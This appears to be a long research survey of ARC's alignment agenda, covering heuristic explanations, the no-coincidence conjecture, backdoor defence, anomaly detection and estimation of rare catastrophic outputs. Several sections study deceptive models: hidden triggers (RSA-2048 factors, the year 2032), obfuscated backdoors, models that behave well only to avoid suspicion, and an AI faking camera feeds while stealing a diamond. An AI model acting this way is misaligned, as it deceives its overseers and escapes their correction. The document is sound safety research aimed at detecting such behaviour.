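An estimator also needs some way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Somebody could "explain" why a circuit always outputs 1 by going through every possible input, but this leaves the reader wondering why every single case happened to work out. ARC's answer in 2024 was **surprise accounting**, which measures an explanation in bits. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. The score has two parts:

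total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first part counts the free choices in the explanation, or the places where it worked out by chance. A longer explanation usually increases the first part and reduces the second, so an extra detail is worth including only if it removes more surprise than it adds.

Hilton demonstrated this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Eight inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, each with seven AND or OR gates, and a final OR gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. If each output were a coin toss, that would be 256 bits of surprise.

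| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so pointing out the final gate takes one bit and removes almost 150. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and removes slightly more than 15, by showing that the two halves tend to disagree, so it is barely worth mentioning by itself. Describing the pattern of AND and OR gates takes another 7 bits and completes the explanation. It shows that the bottom half is always the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and the final OR gate outputs TRUE.

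By this measure, a table of memorised facts can be an acceptable explanation of a network that has only memorised them, as long as no shorter explanation exists. The method also suggests when to stop looking, because there is no reason to expect a better explanation once the total surprise is no greater than the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour.

The 2022 paper had suggested a cruder score that counted the full length of an argument against it, but acknowledged that this seemed unreasonable because not every step is a surprise. The newer version still depends on a choice of starting assumptions. The final gate adds one bit because the gate is assumed to have been equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If more types of gate were possible, the same observation would add more bits. The choice is harmless for a toy circuit, but nobody knows the right list of alternatives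 for the parts of a trained network.

ARC hoped to avoid writing explanations by hand. Developers would set up a general explanation with many adjustable numbers, and gradient descent would tune them to reduce the total surprise. ARC expected this would have to happen while the network was training, since someone who looked only at the finished weights might never find a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

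### Estimators that cannot predict their own errors

The six properties from 2022 do little to specify how an estimate should relate to earlier and later estimates. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes two more requirements for this relationship, both adapted from probability theory.

ARC's summary of the paper gives the example of estimating the sum of twenty digits, the sixth after the decimal point in the square root of each whole number from 101 to 120. Without any calculation, the natural guess for each digit is 4.5, so the estimated sum is 90. One argument is a calculation of the square root of 101, which shows that its digit is 5 and raises the estimate to 90.5. A second argument shows that the digit for 102 is 4, which lowers the estimate back to 90.

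Suppose the estimator has only the first argument and must estimate what its answer will be once it also has the second. It should use 4.5 for the unknown next digit, which again gives 90.5. The paper calls this property **iterated estimation**. The current estimate should equal the current estimate of any later estimate that uses more arguments. An estimator without this property would give one answer while predicting that further arguments would, on average, move it to a particular different answer, which it should already have given.

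The other requirement is **error orthogonality**, which means roughly that the estimator's errors should be uncorrelated, by its own calculation, with the estimates it makes from the arguments it has. If it calculated that its high estimates were usually too low, for instance, those estimates should already have been higher. The two requirements limit what counts as a good estimator, but they don't provide one.

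### What was still missing

In 2022 ARC knew of no estimator with all six of the original properties. Its best candidate lacked the "respect for proofs" property, and fixing this was already ARC's research priority for formalising the presumption of independence. The two requirements from 2024 made the goal harder to meet. ARC has also had to argue separately that every surprising behaviour has an explanation, because an estimator can't use an argument that doesn't exist.

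Anomaly detection has progressed even less. Christiano had suggested backdoors as a clean test, since a backdoored model produces the same output by two different mechanisms and the experimenter knows which one produced it. ARC was working on the special case in which covariance propagation correctly predicts how much a model's output varies in training. Most of the detectors in the quirky-model experiments did not start from an explanation of the model's normal behaviour, so even a perfect score would not have shown that the original plan works.

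The researcher who described ARC's agenda in 2026 listed anomaly detection as an optional part of it, "mostly on the back burner". The researcher wrote that the idea sounds sensible in English, but "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture". Some colleagues were still optimistic that it could be done, but the researcher could not begin to say how it would work and did not think anyone else at ARC could either.

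## Does every behaviour of a neural network have an explanation that can be found?

Heuristic arguments are useful to ARC only if networks behave as they do for reasons that can be stated in an argument. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026), who was back as executive director, described the agenda as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely true. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, and he gives this less than even odds.

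Nobody can yet explain a large language model in this sense. Researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves random maths problems by testing it, but they cannot work out that rate from its weights.

### Outrageous coincidences

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, asked why mathematicians believe statements they can't prove. For example, they believe that every digit appears equally often in π, though nobody has proved it. If 3 made up 11% of the digits instead of 10%, they would expect a reason, and they have seen no sign of one. Gowers's **no-coincidence principle** is that whenever an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it, though the reason need not be a proof.

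The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) gives the example of Chebyshev's bias. Below 100, 13 primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 and only 11 leave a remainder of 1, and the primes with remainder 3 stay ahead most of the time as the numbers grow. Roughly speaking, the two remainders are equally common when primes and their powers are counted together, but the square of every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1, so fewer of the primes themselves do. Mathematicians accepted this reason long before they could prove the bias, and the usual proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, recounts how Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude proved the hypothesis itself in November 2026, but the usual proof of the bias also needs an assumption that the hypothesis doesn't supply.

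Jacob Hilton of ARC gave a rule for recognising coincidences that need no explanation. Ten bits are enough to specify any one of 1,024 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten should happen by chance. The principle applies only when such coincidences happen much more often than chance predicts.

Christiano's evidence for the first bet is that people have eventually understood essentially every surprising result of this kind, from billiard balls that drift to one side of a table to search algorithms that work far better than expected. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, is less sure. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he offers the Hadamard conjecture as a possible counterexample. It says that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half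 their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe the conjecture, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to believe either that it is false or that everyone has missed a simple reason for it to be true, and Matolcsi found this an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda.

### A version that could be false

An informal principle is hard to argue about, so ARC wanted a precise version. Its researchers first tried counting triangles in random graphs, but the principle turned out to be true there for an uninteresting reason, and they then moved to circuits.

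The final version uses reversible circuits, in which every gate sends different inputs to different outputs. The circuit C has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. To generate one at random, ARC suggests stacking n² layers of n gates, connecting three randomly chosen wires to each gate, and giving each gate one of the 40,320 reversible rules for three bits.

The coincidence is a property called P(C): no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 4ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs as well as a truly random shuffle would, each of these has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing an output with the same ending, so

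chance that none of them does ≈ (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(4ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

With n = 10 there are about a million such inputs, and around 1,024 should produce a match. The chance of no match is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits nevertheless produce no match for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the n zeros at the end of each input into n ones.

The **computational no-coincidence conjecture** is that a verifier V exists. V is an algorithm that takes a circuit C and an advice string π, and its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. It must meet two conditions:

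- For every C that has the property P(C), some advice string makes V accept, and its length is at most polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice string exists.

The advice is meant to point out the structure that makes the coincidence happen. Unlike a proof checker, V may accept a circuit that lacks the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest. It has about a 37% chance of having the property, so it would not be an outrageous coincidence if it did. Since V must accept every such circuit that has the property, the observation about the first n bits should be enough for it to accept, and it will sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the property.

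ARC discarded two simpler versions. In one, the coincidence was that a circuit always outputs 1, but deep random circuits often give the same output for every input, and a verifier could ignore the advice and test a few random inputs. The other used circuits that never output all zeros. This made testing useless, but it still assumed that random circuits behave like random functions, and they don't. Reversible circuits appear to avoid both problems. When n is 100, a tester would need about 10³⁰ tries to find a match in a typical circuit, so a verifier learns nothing from a few tests without a match.

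### What it would take to settle the conjecture

The conjecture is a weakened form of NP = coNP, an equation in complexity theory. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP contains those for which every "no" has one. Most theorists think the two classes differ. Checking P(C) is at least as hard as any problem in coNP, because any ordinary circuit can be turned into a reversible one that flips the last n bits when the ordinary circuit outputs 0 and otherwise changes nothing. The new circuit has the property exactly when the old one never outputs 1. If the conjecture required V to reject 100% of random circuits that lack the property, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP. It requires only 99%, so V can make rare mistakes, and ARC hopes this makes the conjecture much easier to satisfy.

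This also makes the conjecture very hard to refute outright. If NP equalled coNP, every circuit with the property would have a short proof of it, and the conjecture would hold as long as fewer than 1% of random circuits have the property. Refuting it would therefore mean proving that NP and coNP differ, which would also settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP. A refutation that assumes some standard belief in cryptography is more realistic. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by sheer luck. The researchers still think they could find a verifier that probably works.

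As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* starts from a slightly weaker version, in which the 99% covers only random circuits without the property, and proves that under a plausible extra assumption it implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Hilton was happy with either the original or the weaker version. The two differ in substance only if random circuits often have the property, and he said ARC would then have to abandon the conjecture, because the property would no longer be a coincidence. In 2025, John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson brought the question closer to machine learning by showing that certain very wide, randomly initialised neural networks have nearly independent outputs, which makes these networks a candidate to replace the circuits.

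AI has so far disproved a different ARC conjecture, a strengthened form of the matching sampling principle. The principle is ARC's current conjecture about estimating a network's behaviour. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported the disproof, by an internal OpenAI model, on 4 December in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. They said it only slightly reduced their confidence in the beliefs ARC holds more deeply.

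Even a proof of the no-coincidence conjecture would not establish everything ARC needs. The verifier might accept advice that doesn't describe any recognisable structure, and ARC thinks unsatisfying reasons are more likely to make the conjecture true than false. The conjecture also doesn't cover how to find the advice.

### Why finding the explanation may be harder

Christiano defends the second bet by comparing gradient descent with mathematicians, who discovered thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and then reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behaviours, so it might be able to find explanations for them too, if researchers knew how to set up the search. But mathematicians choose what to study, and they may have favoured phenomena they had some hope of understanding.

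Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that every behaviour has an explanation that can be found. An **indistinguishability obfuscator** rewrites a program without changing what it does. If two programs have the same length and give the same output for every input, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can tell their obfuscated versions apart, even if one original was elegant and the other a mess. Most cryptographers believe such obfuscators exist.

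A neural network is a program, so somebody could in principle obfuscate its weights. This is compatible with the bet that explanations exist, because the advice string could contain the original program and the obfuscator's random choices. A verifier could then repeat the obfuscation and check that it produced the same weights. But somebody who had only the finished weights might have no practical way to recover the original program or those choices.

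Christiano, Hilton and two colleagues formalized the worry and proved theorems about it in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). In their game, an attacker starts with a function and receives a randomly chosen input, the trigger. The attacker must change the function's answer on the trigger while leaving almost every other answer alone. The defender then receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which. A class of functions is defendable if the defender can nearly always succeed.

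A defender with unlimited computing power can win if the altered share of inputs is small enough compared with one divided by the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension also determines how many examples a learner needs, and the defender's strategy relies on learning. The defender can label random inputs with the suspect function, train a new function on those labels, and compare the two on the input in question. The random inputs will almost certainly include none of the altered ones, so the new function should give the original answer.

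The same trick works with limited computing power, so any class that a computer can learn efficiently is also efficiently defendable. The converse is false. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, defence is easier than learning. An altered answer that affects very few inputs has to lie at the end of an unusually long branch, so the defender can check the branch's length.

The last theorem is that no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size, if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible and a standard cryptographic assumption holds. An attacker can build a program that outputs a random-looking bit for each input, flip the bit on the trigger, and obfuscate the result. The original and flipped bits look equally random to the defender. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient method can find every backdoor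 from the weights alone. However, the theorem assumes an attacker who hides the change on purpose, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything so well hidden.

### Watching the network learn

ARC's answer is to build the explanation during training. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, describes the method in a personal account of the agenda that ARC published in June 2026. Each new piece of structure is recorded as training puts it into the weights, then added to the advice. If a model learns a scientific fact that people don't know and uses it in a harmful plan, the advice should already contain that fact, so an estimate of the model's chance of causing a catastrophe could take it into account. Winer thinks it is loosely correct to describe this as training a second model that is honest by design.

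The advice might be a recipe for producing the network. AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself, has an extremely short recipe consisting of the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. Following it takes as long as training did, so an overseer would also need faster recipes, which would be longer. Winer suggests that the advice could be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last. He doesn't fully understand how this fits with watching the training process.

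Winer acknowledges that ARC does not "have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and he expects that continued failure to find good toy examples "will be a huge red flag". This gap is more serious than an unproved conjecture, because ARC cannot yet demonstrate the method even on an example of its own choosing.

Watching training also creates a practical problem, which Matolcsi raised in 2025. Most of a language model's training is spent predicting the next word, so the explanation must begin there, before anyone knows which behaviours will matter. A company might also have finished that stage long before ARC's method was ready. Matolcsi thought this could make the plan unworkable unless the company agreed to train a new model from scratch.

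### Facts that have no explanation inside the network

Matolcsi volunteered to write up ARC's plans while he worked there, but he never felt he understood Christiano's and Xu's thinking well enough. ARC supported his decision to publish his doubts after he left, and its *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends the resulting posts.

Matolcsi worried most about what he called empirical regularities. A language model that reads "Barack" predicts "Obama". The reason lies in American history, so an explanation of the network has to accept this as a brute fact. But if brute facts are allowed, "the model behaves nicely when asked to" might count as one too, and the explanation would miss a model that behaves nicely only to avoid suspicion. He did not see how ARC could decide which brute facts to allow.

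In 2025 an ARC researcher replied, at first hoping to postpone the question, but then conceded that Matolcsi was basically right and that no realistic application could avoid it. A bolder reply came in 2026 from somebody newly back at ARC, almost certainly Christiano. In 2025 ARC was willing to treat some logical facts as brute, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess. It now aims to explain everything that is purely computational and to accept brute facts only about the data. It also prefers the simplest facts that are sufficient. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of the model, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should not select it. This answer is clearer than ARC's earlier one, but it still needs a working way to separate facts about the data from the workings of the network, which ARC has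 left for later.

Matolcsi also worried that a search that rewards deeper explanations might pursue the wrong ones. A model may represent that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing that gravity accounts for both. The search might then use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory and never find the model's deceptive plans. One reply was that gradient descent already determines what a model memorises and what it derives, and the search could follow the same division. Matolcsi answered that gradient descent only has to make the model perform well, whereas the search must also explain scheming, even where doing so does not improve performance.

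In the 2026 reply, ARC tries to remove the choice. For a network with a trillion parameters, it now wants one explanation of roughly the same size that covers all the structure the network has learned. The explanation would leave out unstructured details, which an estimator would handle by computing for longer. Christiano admitted that this makes the overall agenda look much more ambitious.

Other difficulties come from outside the network. If a model uses a Python interpreter, searches the web or talks to people, an explanation of its success has to account for those interactions too. Christiano suggested that ARC could train on predictions to learn facts about the environment, such as that a calculator gives correct answers. He accepted that someone would still have to decide which facts to include.

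People often explain events by somebody's goals. For example, there is food in the shop because competent employees want to stock the shelves. But the explanation "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" applies equally well to an AI that honestly guards the diamond and one that steals it. If the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the work, explaining the result by their goals has the same weakness. Christiano agreed with Matolcsi about the case where the AI builds another AI, and he lowered the ambition. He said ARC's methods are for aligning systems built in the current way and don't guarantee that an aligned system will succeed in aligning its successors.

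### Whether explanations would be useful

In his other two posts, Matolcsi assumed that ARC would get its explanations and asked what it could do with them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* covers the plan to flag behaviour that arises for a new reason. ARC often studied an easier case in which developers have a slow model they trust and want to know when a fast model would disagree with it. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could match up the two models' reasoning. A strong chess program and a search of every possible game often choose the same move, but there is no reason to expect the program's internal steps to correspond to parts of the search.

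He also expected constant false alarms, because an AI could set one off by protecting the diamond in a new way. This would happen if it built nanobots to fight a robber's nanobots, and perhaps also if it faced an unfamiliar drill. His colleagues agreed about the nanobots but thought only something that outlandish would cause a false alarm.

ARC proposed detecting tampering by its fragility. If half of an honest guard's actions are deleted, the diamond may disappear, but the cameras will still agree with one another. Deleting half of a thief's actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. Matolcsi liked the idea but saw little connection between it and heuristic arguments. It also fails when a robber attacks the cameras too, because deleting half the guard's actions then leaves half the cameras faked, and ARC had no answer to this. He was also unsure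 whether a scheming model's betrayal would count as a new reason, since the model had been seeking power all along.

In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi discussed ARC's plan to calculate how often a model would cause a disaster too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each of these qualities appears in 2 of 10,000 test prompts. If they are independent, all three occur together about 8 times in a trillion. In real prompts they probably occur together more often than that, but this is a fact about people that the network's weights may not contain. ARC usually answered that an estimate needs to be only as good as what the model itself "knows". Matolcsi spent a year there without learning exactly what this meant. He thought that if it meant extracting the model's own estimate of when to misbehave, ARC was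 back to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

An example from Christiano shows how small the relevant probability can be. A model might behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but testers who don't know them can't show them to it. Any set of prompts the testers construct will have almost no chance of containing the factors, so the estimated risk will be almost zero and training to reduce it will have no effect. ARC acknowledged the problem and, according to Matolcsi, had proposed no solution.

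The researcher who replied in 2025 found three objections the most worrying: the false alarms, the tiny probabilities lost in the noise, and the empirical regularities. Matolcsi gave the full plan roughly no chance of working and reported that his former colleagues usually put it at 10–20%. But he said he would be extremely impressed, and would have some hope for realistic models, if ARC could produce a single method that explained several networks performing different algorithmic tasks. Christiano has accepted much the same test. Because these tasks involve no outside data, ARC couldn't excuse a failure to explain the networks by calling their behaviour a brute fact.

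## What is ARC trying to show now, and how far has it got?

In 2025 ARC gave its work on explanations a measurable target. Its researchers want to estimate a network's average output from its weights, at least as accurately as they could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. For safety, the average that matters is how often a model does something catastrophic. Testers will probably never see a failure that happens once in a trillion uses.

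### Risks too rare to sample

ARC's *Competing with sampling* begins with a simple training scheme. Developers build a catastrophe detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for anything else. The detector could be a team of AI models that examines each output closely. The developers then search for the kinds of input on which the model being trained fails most often, and adjust its weights so that it fails less often on them. A model smarter than the detector might fool it. ARC hopes to prevent this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which treats an output that looks safe for an unusual reason as if it were catastrophic. But even with a perfect detector, developers would still have to measure a tiny failure rate, and ARC is now working on that problem.

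ARC's example is a detector that returns 1 only if an output meets three conditions. Suppose the conditions are independent and each holds for one output in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸, and detecting the risk by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ trials. Somebody who knew the detector's structure could instead estimate each condition separately and multiply the results, using about 3 million trials in all. This shortcut relies on the conditions being independent. If all three always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

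ARC expects the structure of real networks to be far too complicated for a person to follow, so it doesn't plan to show its explanations to people. An explanation would be a formal object, possibly as large as the network, and an algorithm would use it to calculate the estimate. Developers could then use gradient descent to lower the estimated risk of a failure, even one that nobody had ever seen. Ordinary training responds only to failures that turn up in its samples.

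ARC ran its first experiments on rare outputs in 2024, using small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with one to four layers. Wilson Wu and Jacob Hilton chose a word fragment to stand in for the catastrophe, and estimated how often a model would rank it as the most likely next one. They compared two approaches with plain sampling. **Importance sampling** searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects for how unlikely those inputs were. **Activation extrapolation** fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, and uses its tail to estimate the chance of the rare output. Both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

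This result was awkward for ARC, because activation extrapolation is closer to what ARC wants to do than importance sampling is. Hilton still argued for methods that look inside the model in an October 2025 talk, *Low Probability Estimation*. He imagined a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Importance sampling has to find inputs that set off the bad behaviour, and a model could have a trigger that no search would find. That is a reason to want a better method, but the 2024 experiments did not produce one.

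### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls its conjecture the **matching sampling principle**, or MSP. It concerns a network M with weights θ and two inputs, a context c and a random input x. The task is to estimate the network's average output over all values of x for a given context. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of weights has an explanation π, whose length is at most a fixed multiple of the number of weights. Given θ, π, c and a tolerance ε, the estimator must meet three conditions:

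- **Time:** G takes at most a constant times Time(M)/ε², where Time(M) is the time the network needs for one run.
- **Error:** G's squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, averaged in the same way.
- **Method:** G is mechanistic.

The bounds match what sampling achieves with 1/ε² runs of the network. If ε is 0.01, that is 10,000 runs. For a network that outputs 0 and 1 equally often, the variance is 0.25, so the average squared error is 0.25 / 10,000 = 0.000025, and the estimate is typically off by about 0.005.

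Ordinary sampling already meets the time and error bounds, so everything new in the conjecture depends on the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. ARC's researchers say their opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide their own work. Those opinions are enough to judge a particular algorithm, but an outsider would have to agree with ARC on what the word means before trying to refute the general principle.

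An earlier version of the principle had no context, so an explanation could satisfy it by just containing the network's average output, which G would then copy. A random context prevents this. If it is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ different averages to estimate, far too many for a short explanation to list. To estimate most of them well, G needs information about how the network works. ARC requires accuracy only on average over contexts because a context might contain an arbitrary computer program, and the explanation, written before anyone has chosen the context, couldn't include information about that program.

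#### Why structure might be enough

ARC believes the principle because it thinks a sampler can only pick up patterns that have a cause. Suppose a simple argument implies that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the gap is too large to be chance, ARC expects something in the circuit to account for it. Perhaps several gates share an input. The explanation can then include this fact, and the estimator can use it to correct its answer without running the circuit.

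Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. Nothing deeper explains the 49%, so the explanation should include only the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant. The estimator can then check the 1,024 cases. If it has time for only 512, it counts those and assumes that the rest are split evenly. Its squared error is then a little lower than a sampler's, but of the same order.

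The principle is limited to matching sampling because some of what a network does is effectively random, and nobody can predict it without computing it. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling in every case would do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have much more structure. The bounds ARC is trying to prove would not guarantee this.

#### Finding the explanation

An explanation is only useful if someone can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, called **train and explain**. It requires every training algorithm to have a matching explaining algorithm that takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. The explaining algorithm receives the same random seed as the training, so it can follow each step and record structure as it enters the weights. If explaining took as long as training, the total cost would double. *Competing with sampling*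 calls this "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe", though a company in a close race might disagree.

The estimator doesn't have to check that the explanation is true. Suppose the training algorithm tried many random sets of weights and kept one whose average output was high by luck. The explaining algorithm would have access to this process but might be unable to produce a short proof of the result, so the estimator would have to use the explanation without verifying it. ARC accepts this because the developers would run the explaining algorithm themselves. If the explanation came from an untrusted source, there would be no such guarantee that it was true.

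### What counts as mechanistic

ARC explains "mechanistic" mostly through examples. Suppose a simple argument puts a network's average output at 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling extrapolates from those 100 inputs to the rest and gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 for 20-bit inputs. It counts the 100 observed outputs and keeps its original estimate of 0 for the rest, because it has found nothing in the network's structure that links them to those 100.

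If the network does always output 1, the sampler is right and the mechanistic estimator is badly wrong until it receives an explanation. ARC accepts this because a deceptive model might behave well on every input that testers try. In ARC's June 2026 overview, Winer states the rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to each part of a model, so if two neurons rise and fall together on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator may not treat them as correlated in general.

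Winer also gives an example from number theory in which the mechanistic answer is much better. The Liouville function is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for numbers with an odd number. The task is to estimate its average over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion). Suppose somebody checks 1,000 of them and finds 530 values of +1 and 470 of −1, which add up to 60. Sampling divides 60 by 1,000 and gives an estimate of 0.06. The mechanistic method treats the unchecked values as averaging zero and unrelated to the checked ones, so it divides 60 by 2³⁰ and gives about 0.00000006.

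If the values behave like coin tosses, the true average will typically be within about 0.00003 of zero, while a sampler who checks 1,000 numbers will typically be off by about 0.03. The sampler's method is non-mechanistic because it generalizes from the checked numbers to the unchecked ones, not because it chooses at random which numbers to check.

The mechanistic answer relies on the values being uncorrelated with one another. Winer wrote in June, when the Riemann hypothesis was still open, that this was unproved but would follow from the hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude have since proved the hypothesis, as Snider recounts, but it implies a narrower result, that the sum of the function over the numbers up to x grows no faster than x^(1/2 + δ) for any δ above zero. The average therefore shrinks almost as fast as it would for coin tosses, which supports an estimate close to zero when x is large.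 This does not imply that the individual values are independent.

### Results for random objects

The first problem ARC solved under the new standard starts with k random directions in n-dimensional space, each of which marks off the half of space on its side. The task is to estimate, for the particular directions given, the chance that a random point lies in all k halves. This is the same as estimating how often a one-layer network outputs only zeros if it uses ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

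ARC's algorithm adds one half-space at a time and keeps a simple polynomial that approximates the result so far. The polynomial's degree depends on the computing budget. In 100 dimensions, with enough time for a million samples, the degree is 3, because 100³ is a million. The obvious way to fit the polynomial takes time proportional to 1/ε⁴, which is slower than sampling. ARC reduced this to roughly 1/ε² by writing the polynomials in a more convenient form.

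In 2025 ARC reported that the algorithm competes with sampling in theory and in practice. The same approach works for the fraction of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, and for the permanent of a random grid of 1s and −1s. (A permanent is calculated like a determinant, but without the minus signs.) On its blog, ARC groups these problems as averages of random products. In 2025 it had no general solution for half-spaces whose directions come from a lopsided distribution, or for half-spaces chosen by a learning algorithm.

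#### Wide random networks

ARC's most complete result concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights, as they have before training. MLPs are the simplest kind of neural network, in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. In 2025 ARC had a proof sketch and an experiment. In May 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues) provided full proofs and many more experiments.

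The method in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* is cumulant propagation, which is applied one layer at a time without ever running the network on an input. The paper reports that the researchers found the details that make the method accurate only because they had set out to beat sampling.

One of these details is how a cumulant's size depends on the network's width, n, the number of neurons in each layer. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, or 1/16 at width 256, so an approximation that leaves out its higher powers causes little error. The variance of a single neuron doesn't shrink with width, so the same approximation causes a large error there. The new algorithm therefore handles repeated appearances of the same neuron separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this adjustment and a related one, the error stopped falling as the networks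 got wider.

They proved two theorems about networks with a fixed number of layers as the width n grows. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of ε. The basic algorithm takes at most this long, up to a constant factor. A second version stores the higher cumulants more compactly and takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster than sampling by a factor of n, provided that ε² is no larger than about 1/n².

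At width n = 256, for instance, a sampler needs 65,536 runs to bring its squared error down to 1/n² of the output's variance. Tracking only averages and covariances gives an error of that order with roughly the compute of 256 runs, ignoring constant factors. Those constants matter in practice, and they grow as the network gets deeper.

The theorems cover networks with polynomial activation functions. ReLU is not a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs to it with more work. For now, the evidence for ReLU networks is experimental. At width 256, the compact version was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, it began to do worse than sampling once it included fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of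 its running time on operations that make up only a small part of that count.

Wu and colleagues also tested the method on rare events, which are the reason ARC is interested in these estimates. They estimated how often one of the final values of a width-256 network would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take. With that many samples, plain sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. The new method's typical error was under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were almost 10,000 times smaller.

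This is progress since 2024, though on an easier problem, because a high value in a random network comes from many small influences adding up and nobody has hidden it. The method reached probabilities of about one in 50 million, whereas the probability in ARC's example of three conditions is one in 10¹⁸.

Finally, Wu and colleagues used these estimates instead of samples to train a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent. They suggest that this is because their guarantees apply to random networks, and a student stops being random as soon as it starts to learn.

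### Trained networks

Random networks aren't dangerous, so the results will matter for safety only if ARC can extend them to trained ones. ARC is betting that it should understand random networks first, because a trained network still contains much of the randomness it started with. A researcher who can't account for that randomness will have trouble telling whether an explanation has missed anything important.

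ARC's first serious attempt concerned a network with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer of weights stays random, and gradient descent trains the second. Cumulant propagation should not work here, because it leaves out the high-order cumulants, and training can produce second-layer weights that make them large. The explanation π also has a role in this problem, unlike in the problems with random objects.

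ARC approximates the network with a polynomial and uses the polynomial's coefficients as the explanation. It believes that an explaining algorithm can learn these coefficients while gradient descent trains the network. The estimator then has to add up an infinite series built from them. Brute force is fast enough for this if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. For a layer that is large but not enormous, ARC needed a faster way to find the terms that matter, and in 2025 it had only a partial solution. It did not yet know whether, on a real computer, the finished algorithm would be faster than sampling.

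ARC has also studied trained networks small enough to analyze by hand. Its AlgZoo is a collection of tiny models trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a short list. The models have fewer than 1,500 parameters, according to the reading list in AIcrowd's *problem setup*. ARC believed it more or less fully understood one with 32 parameters, but failed to fully understand one with 432 despite substantial effort.

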